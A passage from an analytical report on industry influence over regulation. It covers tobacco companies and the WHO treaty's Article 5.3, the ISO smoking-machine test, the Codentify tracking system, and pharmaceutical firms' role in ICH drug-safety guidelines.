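The guidelines apply to the whole tobacco industry, including state-owned companies. A government that owns a tobacco company should put different people in charge of the company and of health policy, and should keep the company's representatives off its delegations to the conference. Assunta's index, which civil society groups compile from public information, suggests that China does neither. Countries receive up to 100 points, with more points for more interference. China has the full 20 points for industry participation in policy, including the maximum for letting the industry join or sponsor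 its delegations. Yet it has only 13 of a possible 25 points for lacking preventive measures, such as codes of conduct for officials, a better result than four-fifths of the countries surveyed. Such measures evidently do little when the industry is part of the government that applies them.

Separating the two roles would help, but the treasury would still have an interest in cigarette sales. Lebanon and Tunisia both lowered tobacco taxes to support their state-owned companies, according to Assunta, and Tunisia's finance minister was also president of the company's board. Such a case is hard to call corporate capture, because the state put its own aim of raising revenue ahead of its aim of protecting health.

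Researchers know little about how well Article 5.3 works where the state owns tobacco companies. Fooks and colleagues left the recommendations on state-owned companies out of their scoring, noting that most of these companies had since gone private. In countries with state-owned companies, Lee and colleagues found no significant link between interference scores and the strength of tobacco policy, and the scores were not significantly higher than elsewhere. They suggest that a monopoly may have less reason to advertise, but also that their sample was too small.

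### How far governments have carried it out

The fullest count is by Fooks and colleagues, who checked 155 parties' reports to the treaty secretariat against national laws, codes of conduct, and databases on political donations and conflicts of interest. They chose the 24 recommendations they considered most relevant to political influence and gave each government one point for every one it had acted on by January 2015.

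On average, governments had implemented 16% of the recommendations. Of the 155 governments, 128 had at least one measure that fitted the guidelines, but 106 of those (83%) had adopted fewer than a third of the recommendations. Only eight had adopted more than half.

Much of this modest total came from older laws that had nothing to do with tobacco. For example, 61 parties had general rules against gifts to officials, but 27 of these rules did not cover the head of state and 13 did not cover ministers. Mongolia allowed gifts worth up to an official's monthly salary. Measures that governments introduced because of the treaty mostly applied only to health ministries.

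The study probably missed some action. Governments' reports were poor, only 15 of the 104 governments the researchers emailed replied, and informal habits, such as a ministry declining meetings, leave few written records. But the study also gave governments a full point for acting on only part of a recommendation, which raises the figures. The data are also more than a decade old. By 2025, 102 countries reported at least one measure in line with the guidelines, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization* (Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), though a single measure is a low standard.

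Bhojani and colleagues studied what happens after a government adopts an Article 5.3 policy. India has no national policy, but 19 of its states and territories had their own by 2023, and the study covered 17 of them. The researchers surveyed one tobacco control worker in each and then held 17 group discussions with 258 people, two-thirds of them from government. In nine states, few people outside the health department knew about the policy. One participant did not know whether "tobacco industry" included retailers and wholesalers. Most of the policies provided for a committee to oversee them, but only six or seven of these committees were active (the paper's text and table give different numbers).

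The policies had some effect where someone used them. Eight states had acted on violations, usually when a government agency had taken the industry's money or help. In Tamil Nadu, a letter from the education department ended the industry's support for a spelling competition in government schools. In Meghalaya, the tobacco control office heard that the industry was offering research money to a university and stopped the deal. These accounts come mostly from people who work in tobacco control, and a single researcher coded the discussions. Many participants said they could not judge the overall effect because nobody was monitoring the industry.

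### The move to other ministries and third parties

Political scientists call it *venue shopping* when a lobbyist who meets resistance in one part of government tries another. The guidelines address this by covering every branch of government that could affect tobacco policy. But Fooks and colleagues found only 12 governments with formal rules for refusing the industry's help in drafting policy. Only two of the 12 had rules that explicitly covered ministries other than health, and four had rules that covered third parties acting for the industry.

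Tobacco companies have good reason to approach finance and trade ministries, which care about revenue and investment, often carry more weight in cabinet than the health ministry, and deal with companies every day. Norway's finance ministry used the industry's figures on smuggling to set tobacco taxes, despite doubts about their accuracy. In 2010 Latvia barred the industry from its committee on restricting smoking, while a person with reported links to Philip Morris worked in the finance ministry's tax policy department. STOP's *Government Efforts to Protect Policy from Tobacco Industry Interference Deteriorate* (2025), a press release from the campaign network that co-publishes the index, also identifies agriculture ministries as targets.

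Tobacco companies find their best opening in anti-smuggling work, because customs services are short of money and equipment. Assunta counts at least 20 governments that worked with the industry to fight smuggling. Georgia's revenue and customs services accepted detection dogs and drones from Japan Tobacco International, and Uganda's revenue authority accepted a machine for destroying cigarettes from British American Tobacco. Such help brings a company goodwill, regular access to the officials who deal with tobacco taxes, and a chance to argue that higher taxes will increase smuggling.

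Companies can also bypass officials by appealing to more senior people in government. In Britain in 2000, access to the prime minister's office appeared to help the tobacco industry weaken health policy, even though other departments had refused to meet with the industry. Restrictions can also leave out legislators. Canada's guidance on Article 5.3, adopted in December 2024, covers about 350,000 federal officials but exempts members of parliament and senators.

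Two cases in Assunta's survey come close to meeting all four tests for capture. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed delaying standardised cigarette packaging by three years, and the delay went ahead. The country's anti-corruption commission released documents showing that the members had copied their justification from papers supplied by industry lobbyists. In Malaysia, the health ministry wanted a lifelong ban on tobacco purchases by anyone born from 2007 onwards, but the clause containing the ban was removed before parliament passed the law in 2023. In parliament, the deputy health minister conceded that tobacco and vape companies had lobbied for the removal and got it, which is unusually good evidence that lobbying caused the change.

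Companies can lobby through third parties without appearing themselves. In two of the Indian states, participants said that the industry had stopped openly approaching senior health officials and had turned to junior ones, sometimes through front groups or bodies posing as charities. The guidelines recommend that governments require companies to disclose their affiliates and lobbyists, but few governments do, so an official may have no way of knowing who is paying a visitor. Public consultations add to the difficulty because they are open to everyone, including groups that the industry funds. Fooks and colleagues note that tobacco companies helped to make such consultations a standard part of EU policymaking, and that the guidelines do not explicitly address them. The guidelines also do not address trade and investment agreements, which can allow a company to sue a government over a health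 measure.

The preparations for COP11 show how much industry lobbying happens before delegates arrive. The treaty's secretariat warned in October 2025 that the industry was stepping up its efforts to influence the talks. Honduras's foreign ministry had already invited British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International to a meeting to coordinate the country's position, and written contributions from the private sector were due to the government by 20 September. In Brazil, an industry body inside the agriculture ministry met to discuss the conference, and SindiTabaco lobbied the national commission responsible for implementing the treaty. Companies kept out of the conference can still influence the instructions a delegation brings to it. How far they changed those instructions is less clear, since a government with many tobacco farmers has its own reasons to resist controls.

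### Whether the clause works

Governments report periodically to the treaty secretariat on Article 5.3, but the resulting WHO figures show only whether a government has taken any action, not how much. The interference index is more detailed, and its 2025 edition covers 100 countries. Of the 90 that were also in the 2023 edition, 46 had worse scores, 34 had better ones and 10 were unchanged. Brunei had the best score, with 14 points, and the Dominican Republic had the worst, with 98.

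Campaigners compile the index. National civil society groups score their own countries on 20 questions, and the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control and STOP publish the results with support from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation. The report gives sources for the individual incidents, but the scores depend on the judgement of people who want the clause enforced. They also depend on what happens to be public, so a country's score can worsen because a newspaper exposed old dealings.

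The index also combines compliance with the guidelines and the industry's conduct in a single score, since a quarter of the points measure whether a government has adopted preventive measures. Among its key findings, the report counts bans on e-cigarettes and heated tobacco in 46 countries as resistance to the industry, but a government could allow these products on the advice of its own scientists.

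Lee and colleagues tested whether countries with more tobacco industry interference have weaker tobacco control policy and more smoking. They compared 30 countries' scores on the 2019 index with later data on tobacco control measures and daily smoking. For every ten additional points of interference, the share of men who smoked daily was about four percentage points higher, but there was no significant link for women. The link with policy is less certain. In the abstract, higher interference is associated with weaker policy with P = 0.035, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong 3.5% of the time. A table in the same paper shows a smaller link with P = 0.125, which is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. A further check on 72 countries found a significant link with policy.

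Breaking both scores into their parts gave 56 comparisons, of which two were significant. Chance alone would produce about three on average.

Even a firm correlation would not show that Article 5.3 works. Governments that care about smoking are likely to keep companies at a distance and to pass strong laws, even if neither causes the other. The three countries with the worst scores in 2025, the Dominican Republic, Switzerland and the United States, have never joined the treaty. Membership may help, but a powerful industry may also be the reason they stayed out. Brunei had nearly the best possible score on the 2019 index, yet tobacco use there fell only from 16.7% in 2000 to 16.2% in 2020.

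New Zealand fell furthest in the 2025 index, from 2nd place to 53rd. A new government took office in late 2023 and repealed laws that would have cut the nicotine in cigarettes, reduced the number of places selling them and banned sales to a whole generation. *Looking back and planning ahead* (Hoek, Waa and colleagues, 2025) found that members of the governing coalition used arguments about prohibition and illicit trade that tobacco companies often make. In 2024 the government also halved the excise tax on heated tobacco, against the advice of the health ministry and the treasury. Officials had pointed out that Philip Morris, the only supplier, would probably gain most. One of the new ministers had been a corporate affairs manager at the company.

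This establishes that the rules changed in the industry's favor, and it gives some evidence of access and harm. It is still unclear whether the industry caused the change, since politicians who dislike prohibition may repeat a company's arguments because they agree with them.

New Zealand's high rank in 2023 was also misleading. *NZ falls short on protections against tobacco industry lobbying* (Almeida, 2026) reports on a study based on 21 interviews with politicians, officials, journalists and health experts. Melissa-Jade Gregan, who led the study, said the country had never properly implemented Article 5.3. Of the 34 measures in the guidelines, it had largely used only one, a register of meetings with the industry at the health ministry and customs. Politicians decided whether to meet companies based on how it would look in the media. The 2023 rank seems to have reflected a government that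 was hostile to the industry but had few rules in place to bind the next one.

Written rules do not guarantee that the industry stays out of policymaking. In 2010 the Philippines became the first country to adopt a policy on Article 5.3, and the policy covers all public officials. The country has one of the best scores in the index for preventive measures, yet it and China share the worst score for industry participation. In March 2025 the health secretary attended a ceremony at the presidential palace where the social welfare department accepted four mobile laboratories from Philip Morris.

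The better evidence that Article 5.3 can work comes from individual decisions that invoked it. Ethiopia's customs commission ended an agreement with Japan Tobacco International in 2024 to comply with the article. In Finland, the government planned to give tobacco companies a central role in managing cigarette litter under new EU rules on plastic waste. Civil society groups cited Article 5.3 in a complaint to the parliamentary ombudsman, and the government changed the plan. Municipalities now collect the litter and run the awareness campaigns, and the companies pay for both.

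## Rules and tests supplied by tobacco companies themselves

Article 5.3 and its guidelines mainly concern contact between companies and officials. But an industry can also shape a regime by supplying ready-made parts of it, such as a code of conduct, a laboratory test or the software that checks compliance. A government that accepts one saves work and often money, but it also lets the company decide things a regulator normally would, such as what to measure and who sees the data.

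### A marketing code in place of a treaty

Between 1999 and 2001, while governments were preparing and negotiating the WHO tobacco convention, British American Tobacco (BAT), Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International worked on a substitute for it. *Project Cerberus* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2008) describes their plan for a worldwide voluntary code, with an independent body to audit it and an emphasis on preventing youth smoking. The companies announced the code in September 2001 as the International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards, but without the audit body.

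The companies promised to keep their marketing away from non-smokers, particularly the young, but the detailed limits were loose. The companies would stop advertising in publications with more than 25% young readers, so a magazine with a million readers could have 250,000 young ones and still carry cigarette advertisements. Myers (2001), in *Campaign Joins World Health Organization in Exposing Tobacco Industry's 'International Marketing Standards'*, pointed out that several companies already observed a 15% limit in the United States. The code also did not cover discounts, giveaways, point-of-sale advertising or payments to shops for shelf space.

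WHO's *Member states need to take action against tobacco advertising* (2001) urged governments to reject the code. It argued that no advertisement can appeal to a 19-year-old without also appealing to a 17-year-old, and that the companies did not intend to evaluate the results. Canada, Australia, Thailand and other countries had already replaced voluntary agreements with legal bans. WHO and Myers's group, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, both wanted a strong treaty and so had reason to attack the code. But WHO also quoted analysts at the investment bank Credit Suisse First Boston, who suspected that the companies were trying to counter WHO's proposals and noted that many countries' laws were already stricter than the code.

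The code did not stop governments from adopting a treaty in 2003 that requires its parties to ban all tobacco advertising, as far as their constitutions allow. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, searched the companies' files and found no sign that voluntary initiatives like the code had a substantive effect on the negotiations. Most of the files came from BAT, so the evidence may be incomplete.

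The companies offered their code at a bad time, almost a year into formal negotiations and after WHO's inquiry into the industry's conduct had left governments with little reason to trust a promise that nobody would audit. Governments also had a better alternative, because WHO and the World Bank had evidence that comprehensive advertising bans and higher prices reduce smoking. A regulator without a tested alternative would have found the code harder to refuse.

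Under the four tests, Project Cerberus was a failed attempt at capture. The companies had allies in some national delegations but no seat of their own, and the text changed against their interests. Their aim was fairly clearly to pre-empt binding rules. *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues, 2012) lists the code among several initiatives with that purpose.

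The tactic of introducing a weak rule first worked better in Argentina. After industry lobbying, the country adopted two resolutions against signing any treaty that would regulate local tobacco production and consumption. It signed the convention in 2003 anyway, but had not ratified it when Weishaar and colleagues wrote in 2012.

The lack of an auditor mattered in 2008, when a BBC investigation caught BAT breaking its own marketing standards in Malawi, Mauritius and Nigeria, according to CorpWatch's *Absolving Your Sins and CYA*. The company had advertised and sold single cigarettes, which children can afford more easily than a pack, and had sponsored branded concerts with no age limit.

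### A test that measures too little smoke

Governments that limit the tar or nicotine in cigarette smoke usually measure them with a smoking machine that follows ISO standards. The machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. A glass-fibre filter catches the particles, which a laboratory weighs and analyses for nicotine. A gas analyser measures carbon monoxide.

Cigarette makers can lower the result without changing the tobacco by putting a ring of tiny holes in the paper around the filter:

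1. The machine draws the same volume of air through the cigarette on every puff.
2. Part of that air now enters through the holes, so less of it passes through the burning tobacco.
3. Each puff therefore contains less smoke and more clean air.
4. The machine's holder leaves the holes open, and the machine does not puff harder to make up for the weaker smoke.

Smokers' lips and fingers cover some of the filter's ventilation holes, and a smoker who wants more nicotine can puff harder. *A Comparison between Cigarette Topography from a One-Week Natural Environment Study* cites evidence that people who smoked brands labelled "low yield" took larger, longer and more frequent puffs than the smoking machine used in tests did.

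Canada's health ministry has a more intense test, which takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, which compares the two methods on Australian cigarettes, explains that the holder in the intense test also completely blocks the filter's ventilation holes. Suppose half the air in a puff normally comes through the holes. The ISO machine then draws 17.5 millilitres a minute through the tobacco, and the intense test draws 110, over six times as much. The difference in smoke per cigarette is smaller, because a cigarette burns down sooner when the machine puffs harder.

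*Mouth-Level Intake of Benzo[a]pyrene from Reduced Nicotine Cigarettes* gives results from both tests for several Canadian brands. The researchers measured nicotine and benzopyrene, a substance in smoke that causes cancer.

| Brand | Nicotine, ISO test (mg) | Nicotine, intense test (mg) | Benzopyrene, ISO test (ng) | Benzopyrene, intense test (ng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belmont Regular | 0.8 | 1.9 | 9.0 | 18.1 |
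| Belmont Silver | 1.0 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 13.7 |
| Benson & Hedges Silver Menthol | 1.2 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 16.2 |
| Canadian Classics Regular King | 1.3 | 2.7 | 12.1 | 19.4 |

For these brands, the intense test gave 2.1 to 2.6 times as much nicotine as the ISO test. The order of the brands also changed, with Canadian Classics highest in the ISO test and Benson & Hedges highest in the intense one. This weakens the usual defence of the ISO method, that it at least lets people compare brands under the same conditions.

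Pauwels, Boots and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO than ISO*, report that some people puff in ways that can produce more tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide than both tests, including the intense one. No single setting can represent every smoker, but a regulator can choose one that errs towards caution.

### Who kept the ISO method in place

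In *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, Bialous and Yach, who worked for WHO's tobacco programme, used tobacco companies' internal files to study how ISO sets its tobacco standards. They found that the industry, through an international tobacco research body called CORESTA, played a major role in determining the scientific evidence and suggesting the standards that ISO adopted. They concluded that the standards were not adequate to guide regulation and could not support any health claim.

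ISO's representative at the treaty negotiations was a former employee of Imperial Tobacco. Weishaar and colleagues found that tobacco companies valued ISO as a source of information and access.

Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, objects that Bialous and Yach used a few highly selective quotations from company memos to claim that every smoking-machine standard stems from a method the industry developed on its own. The history gives this objection some support, because a government agency endorsed the weak test before it became an international standard. According to *A proposed cigarette emissions topography protocol reflecting smokers’ natural environment use behavior*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published the method in 1967 and ISO adopted it later.

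The stronger charge against the companies is that they helped keep the method after its faults were known. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute concluded that the test did not represent how people smoke. In 2008 the FTC withdrew its guidance that companies could generally cite yields from the test without breaking the law. ISO has kept the old puff settings in its standard method.

There is good evidence that access was unequal and that the test caused harm. Low readings let companies market cigarettes as milder when smokers could get much more tar and nicotine from them than the label suggested. It is harder to establish that the companies' access caused the committee to keep the test. A committee without any tobacco employees might also have kept it, because it was cheap and repeatable, laboratories already used it, and new results could be compared with old ones. A critic would need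 to show that the committee dropped a proposal for a more realistic test because the companies objected.

### The Court of Justice and the unpublished standard

The EU's Tobacco Products Directive limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide, and requires authorities to measure these with ISO methods. The choice of test can decide whether a cigarette is legal. In the Canadian figures, Belmont Regular would meet the nicotine limit under the ISO test but have nearly twice the permitted amount under the intense one.

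A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, together with other organisations, asked the Dutch authorities to use a more realistic test and remove from sale cigarettes that exceeded the limits. The authorities refused, and a court in Rotterdam referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice as case C-160/20. One difficulty was that the EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal, so anyone who wanted to read them had to buy them.

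The Court ruled in February 2022 that the directive required the ISO methods and that this requirement was valid. But it held that a standard can bind the general public only if the EU has published it in the Official Journal. The ISO standards could therefore bind cigarette makers, which had access to them through the national standards bodies, but could not be used against the foundation. The Dutch court then had to decide whether the test met the directive's wider aims, including a high level of health protection.

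The foundation also argued that the directive was invalid under Article 5.3 because tobacco companies had helped write the standards. The Court rejected this argument. It read the article as protecting tobacco policy from the industry's interests, not as banning all industry participation, so the companies' presence at ISO did not by itself invalidate the directive. A challenger who relies on Article 5.3 in an EU court therefore has to show more than that the industry took part.

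The judgment concerned standards that a directive makes mandatory. The Court has dealt separately with harmonised standards, which are voluntary.

### A tracking system from the companies it would track

Cigarette makers get paid when they sell to a distributor, even if the cigarettes later reach smokers untaxed. Smuggled cigarettes are also cheaper, so people buy more of them. *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018) cites estimates that about a third of the world's cigarette exports ended up on the illicit market in the 1990s. The EU sued, and the four largest international companies settled one after another, starting in 2004. Philip Morris International agreed to pay $1.25 billion over 12 years.

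The settlements also required the companies to track their own products. *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* explains that the companies developed a system called Codentify to do so. Philip Morris patented it and in 2010 licensed it free of charge to its three main competitors.

Codentify prints two codes on each pack as it leaves the production line. The first records details such as the time and the machine line. Software uses an encrypted signature to generate the second from the first. A customs officer can check whether this second, 12-character code is valid, but the pack has no physical security feature. Modern tax stamps combine a digital code with hard-to-copy features such as holograms or fluorescent fibres. The firms that make these stamps often also print passports and banknotes.

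A tax authority relies on the codes to learn how many packs a factory made and where each one went. A manufacturer that runs the system controls the evidence used to calculate its own tax bill. Tracking also covers only legally made cigarettes, so a strict system would burden the big companies but not counterfeiters. Both gave the companies a reason to want control of the system.

In November 2012 the parties to the tobacco convention adopted a separate treaty, the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, which requires a worldwide tracking system. Under the protocol, a state's tracking duties "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry". The system must be under the state's control, but governments can make the industry pay for it.

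BAT's 45-page campaign plan for the 2012 conference listed digital coding with Codentify as the company's preferred outcome. BAT was formally excluded from the talks but obtained confidential information about them. It did not get the outcome it wanted. On the four tests, BAT had some irregular access to the negotiations, but the text moved against the industry.

### Making Codentify look independent

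The clause shifted the dispute from the treaty's wording to who counts as the tobacco industry. Before the protocol was complete, the companies had agreed to stress to governments that an "independent reputable organization" would operate Codentify. In 2011 they set up the Digital Coding and Tracking Association in Zurich to promote the system. Its brochure promised full government control but did not mention who had developed the technology.

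The best-documented case is in Kenya, where the revenue authority asked in 2012 for bids to supply tax stamps with a tracking system. BAT worked through FractureCode, a Danish company, instead of bidding itself. Leaked emails show that BAT bought the tender documents for FractureCode, arranged a consultant to represent it and drafted a letter of protest in its name. One BAT manager wrote that without a third party the company's ability "to shape events" would be severely reduced. The Danish embassy also lobbied for FractureCode, and it is unclear whether the embassy or the Kenyan authority knew about BAT's role.

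Kenya chose SICPA, a rival that makes secure tax stamps. The system was fully in place by March 2014. Between 2013 and 2015, legal sales of cigarettes and cigars rose by 49% and tobacco tax revenue rose by 20%. The figures are encouraging, but they compare only two dates in one country, and changes in tax rates or policing could have contributed to the increases.

The companies also sought endorsements. In 2012 Philip Morris gave Interpol €15 million to work with the Zurich association. A BAT manager wrote that Interpol's involvement would make the association and BAT more credible to governments.

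In June 2016, three weeks before the EU ratified the protocol, the association announced that it had sold Codentify to a new company, Inexto, reportedly for one Swiss franc. A Philip Morris spokesperson said Codentify now complied with the tobacco convention. But Inexto's managing director had spent 14 years at Philip Morris, and he and two other senior staff were among Codentify's inventors. Philip Morris still held many of the trademarks in late 2017, but told the *Guardian* in June 2018 that it had since assigned them all to Inexto.

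These documents give unusually direct evidence of what the companies did and why. But Gilmore and colleagues could not see the contracts between the companies and their partners, so it is uncertain how much control the companies kept after the sale. It is also hard to say how far the companies' campaign succeeded. The industry claimed that more than 100 countries used Codentify, but using it to check for counterfeits is different from relying on it to collect taxes.

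The evidence of harm is mixed. In UK seizure data, the large companies' own brands made up 72% of illicit cigarettes in 2014 and 69% in 2016, despite the spread of Codentify. Industry-funded estimates for the EU show these brands' share falling from 89% in 2007 to 58% in 2016. Neither source isolates the effect of Codentify, and a company is not always to blame when its cigarettes reach smugglers. The case for capture would be strongest in a country that adopted Codentify for tax purposes after covert lobbying and then lost revenue. Press reports from Argentina described charges that Philip Morris had used Codentify to hide production and avoid tax, but the charges alone do not prove that it did.

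### The EU's system and the limits of independence

The EU replaced the companies' own tracking with a public system under its 2014 directive. According to *How can tracking and tracing systems give us a look*, the system began in 2019 and was the first to cover a whole region. It records every pack in near real time, from the manufacturer to the last business before the shop. Investigators who seize a pack can find out which shop it was meant for, but the system does not record sales to customers.

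The directive requires each manufacturer to sign a contract with an independent company to store its data. The European Commission approves the company and the contract, and an external auditor checks the company's work. The manufacturer proposes and pays the auditor, whom the Commission must also approve.

Whether this satisfies the protocol depends on what independence means. The protocol allows states to charge the industry, so payment alone need not be a problem. But a storage company or auditor that relies on a manufacturer for its contract has a reason to keep that manufacturer happy. A government could remove this incentive by collecting a fee from the manufacturers and choosing both firms itself.

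The Coalition Against Illicit Trade, a group of businesses founded in 2015, promoted an industry-operated system in the EU's consultation on the rules. Gilmore and colleagues linked six of its seven members to the tobacco industry. The coalition's submissions did not mention these links. Gilmore and colleagues conclude that governments should reject any system based on Codentify or on technology that a tobacco company has ever owned, so that they do not have to keep searching patent registers and company accounts for such links.

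That rule is easy to apply, and it would stop a company from passing the test by selling a patent for one franc. But it could also exclude a firm that bought old technology and has no remaining tie to the industry. Rival suppliers such as SICPA would gain from the exclusion, so their claims about Codentify's defects need checking too. Kenya's experience suggests that governments can adopt the stricter rule, at least for tobacco, because they can buy a working system from another supplier.

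## Pharmaceutical companies as co-authors of drug rules

Unlike health ministries dealing with tobacco, drug regulators want companies to keep developing new products, and they depend on those companies for most of the evidence on whether a medicine is safe. In *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, 2018), an official at NICE, the British body that evaluates treatments, acknowledges "lots of evidence that manufacturer produced information is biased" but says decisions still rely on it overwhelmingly.

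Drug regulators have taken the opposite course to the tobacco treaty by writing guidelines jointly with the industry's trade associations. They do this through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which began in 1990 as a conference. Companies wanted it because each authority's separate requirements raised costs and delayed sales. One early result was the Common Technical Document, a standard format for applications to sell a new drug. *Improving access to quality medicines in East Africa* says that the industry's time, money and motivation played a critical role in such early successes.

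### From proposal to guideline

An ICH guideline begins with a concept paper that sets out its objectives. LIMSWiki's *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* and RAPS describe the five steps that follow.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A working group drafts a technical document | Experts from regulators and industry, by consensus |
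| 2a | The Assembly confirms that there is enough scientific consensus to go on | Regulators and industry |
| 2b | Regulators turn the document into a draft guideline and endorse it | Regulators |
| 3 | Regulators publish the draft and collect comments | Anyone may comment |
| 4 | The Assembly approves the final guideline | Regulators and industry by consensus; regulators alone if that fails |
| 5 | Regulators put the guideline into practice at home | Each regulator |

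Companies have the most influence at the start, when the working group chooses the scientific questions and writes the first text. Regulators can change or keep that text at step 2b. Outsiders usually see a draft only at step 3, and they have to notice that the comment period is open.

Before 2015 the industry had more formal power. Each regulator and each trade association had two seats on a steering committee, and if consensus failed the two sides had equal votes, so a united industry could not be outvoted. The international drug makers' federation also housed the secretariat and at first paid for it. After critics objected that company representatives were chairing committees that set standards, ICH restricted the chair to regulators in 2012.

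The 2015 reform of ICH replaced the steering committee with an Assembly, which chooses topics and approves guidelines, and a Management Committee, which runs operations. It gave regulators the final vote, replaced the industry's direct funding with membership fees and opened the organisation to more countries, but it left the joint working groups in place. Since ICH seldom votes, the reform probably changed the industry's power to block guidelines more than its power to shape them.

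The guidelines are not binding law, but regulators who join ICH commit to implementing them, and Berman (2012) reported that members had adopted every one. Countries outside the founding regions, such as Ghana and Mexico, have also used them. Regulators still have some freedom. For example, ICH asks companies to report a side effect if they suspect that the drug caused it, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants reports of all adverse events, whatever the company thinks of the cause.

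### Shorter safety tests

In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, the sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed examine how ICH changed animal testing in the 1990s. They argue that regulators and large companies used talk of innovation and scientific progress to justify "the lowering and loosening of toxicological standards". On their account, patients got less safety testing in return for a promise of more innovative drugs, and the evidence did not support that promise.

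Wiktorowicz and colleagues give these figures, which they draw from Abraham and Reed's work:

| Requirement | ICH and EU | Canada | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of long-term toxicity tests in animals | 6 months | 18 months before ICH, then 6 | 12 months before ICH, then 6 | 12 months, later 9 |
| Length of treatment for which a drug needs cancer tests in rodents | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months, later 6 |
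| Length of controlled trials in patients with chronic conditions | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months, later set case by case |

The EU appears to have had the shortest toxicity test already, so under harmonisation the others moved towards it, though not all the way. The American figure of nine months is for animals other than rodents, such as dogs, and EUPATI (2015), a European training programme for patients, notes that the EU accepts six months for these too.

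A shorter test lowers safety only if some harmful effects first appear in the months that regulators cut, and the durations alone don't show whether any do. The cancer tests offer better evidence, because Abraham and Ballinger later studied what happened after the change. Their paper, *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (2012), draws on documents and 53 interviews with company scientists, regulators and other experts in Europe and the United States.

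Regulators test drugs for cancer in animals because human cancers can take decades to develop, far longer than a clinical trial lasts. By the late 1970s the authorities in North America, Western Europe and Japan all required companies to dose both rats and mice for most of their lives, typically 18 to 24 months. Abraham and Ballinger point out that ICH therefore had no differences to harmonise here. The industry and European regulators nevertheless proposed dropping the mouse test, arguing that tumours in mice were a poor guide to the risk to people. The FDA refused, because a substance that causes cancer in more than one species is the most likely to cause it in humans.

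In 1997 they reached a compromise that let companies replace the two-year mouse test with a six-month test in genetically engineered mice. Scientists either give these mice a gene linked to cancer or remove one that suppresses tumours. The animals are then already partway to cancer, so a harmful drug should produce tumours sooner. Nobody had yet checked whether the new tests could reliably detect drugs that cause cancer in people.

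The industry then ran the check, a $35 million programme in 55 laboratories. About thirty companies, mostly drug makers, provided the core funding, and all nine members of the steering committee came from industry. Its organisers did not consult the International Agency for Research on Cancer, WHO's cancer research body, whose classifications one leading industry participant dismissed as political.

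Companies were most worried about false alarms, which could stop a profitable drug, and the choice of test substances reflected that. Only six of the 21 compounds cause cancer in humans. Those six went through 32 tests in various kinds of genetically engineered mice. The tests identified them correctly 17 times (53%), missed them nine times and gave an unclear result six times. For compounds that cause cancer in neither rodents nor people, the tests were correct 100% of the time. A former FDA scientist said that regulators would have picked different compounds but went along with the selection.

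The FDA and its European counterpart accepted the programme's favourable reading of these results, although a British government advisory committee concluded that none of the new tests could replace the long mouse study. Companies could choose among the tests, and they seldom used one mouse test that was positive for 60% of the drugs submitted to the FDA with it. They preferred another, known as p53, which was negative for 16 of the 17 drugs submitted to the FDA and all five submitted in Europe. Most of those 16 had tested positive in rats and in laboratory tests for genetic damage. By the mid-2000s regulators doubted that the p53 test was sensitive enough and asked for 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15.

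### The regulators' defence

Regulators and companies describe the same events as a learning process in which they tried a new method together, found its faults and corrected them. They also argue that many of the old tests killed animals but yielded little information. The FDA's copy of a draft ICH guideline, *Guidance on Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials*, lists reducing the use of animals and other resources among its aims, along with faster trials. The mouse tests fit the aim of using fewer animals, since the two-year study needed 50 of each sex at each dose.

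The companies' best example is the single-dose toxicity test, the only test in drug development whose endpoint was the animals' death. NC3Rs, a British centre for reducing animal research, describes in *Single dose acute toxicity studies* how it worked with AstraZeneca and 17 other companies to pool their data. The test proved of little use for finding damage to major organs or choosing doses in later studies, and companies could get the same information from studies they already ran. ICH dropped the requirement in 2009.

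ICH has also tried a better way to decide whether the two-year rat study is necessary. Past data suggested that regulators could sometimes predict the study's outcome from what they already knew about a drug. RAPS's *Rodent carcinogenicity testing* describes a trial of this, in which companies submitted their predictions while the rat studies were still running. From June 2016 they had to submit within the first 14 months of a study, where the limit had been 18. A prediction made before the result is known is much harder to bias than an analysis of old data. The industry's programme for the mouse tests had no comparable safeguard against choosing compounds that suited the industry.

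The defence is therefore convincing for the single-dose test and weaker for the engineered mice. But the 53% figure overstates the problem with the mice, because it comes from only six carcinogens and measures the mouse test alone. ICH also required a two-year rat study, and American government scientists found that the two tests together did better than the mouse test by itself. Abraham and Ballinger show that regulators accepted a greater risk of missing a carcinogen, but they do not identify a drug that caused cancer in patients as a result.

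### Who was missing from the table

*Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* (Berman, 2017) identifies two ways in which a committee can come to favour an industry without anyone breaking the law. Regulators may depend on the industry for information, or they may hear mainly from the industry because other interests are absent. Neither is proof of capture, but both help distinguish the ICH cases. For the engineered mice, companies supplied the money, the compounds and most of the judgement, and the experts most likely to disagree were left out. For the single-dose test, many companies pooled their results and published the analysis, so outsiders could criticise it.

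Animal welfare groups do little to check companies here because both want fewer tests, and in Krishna and Morgan's model a second adviser with the same bias adds little to the first.

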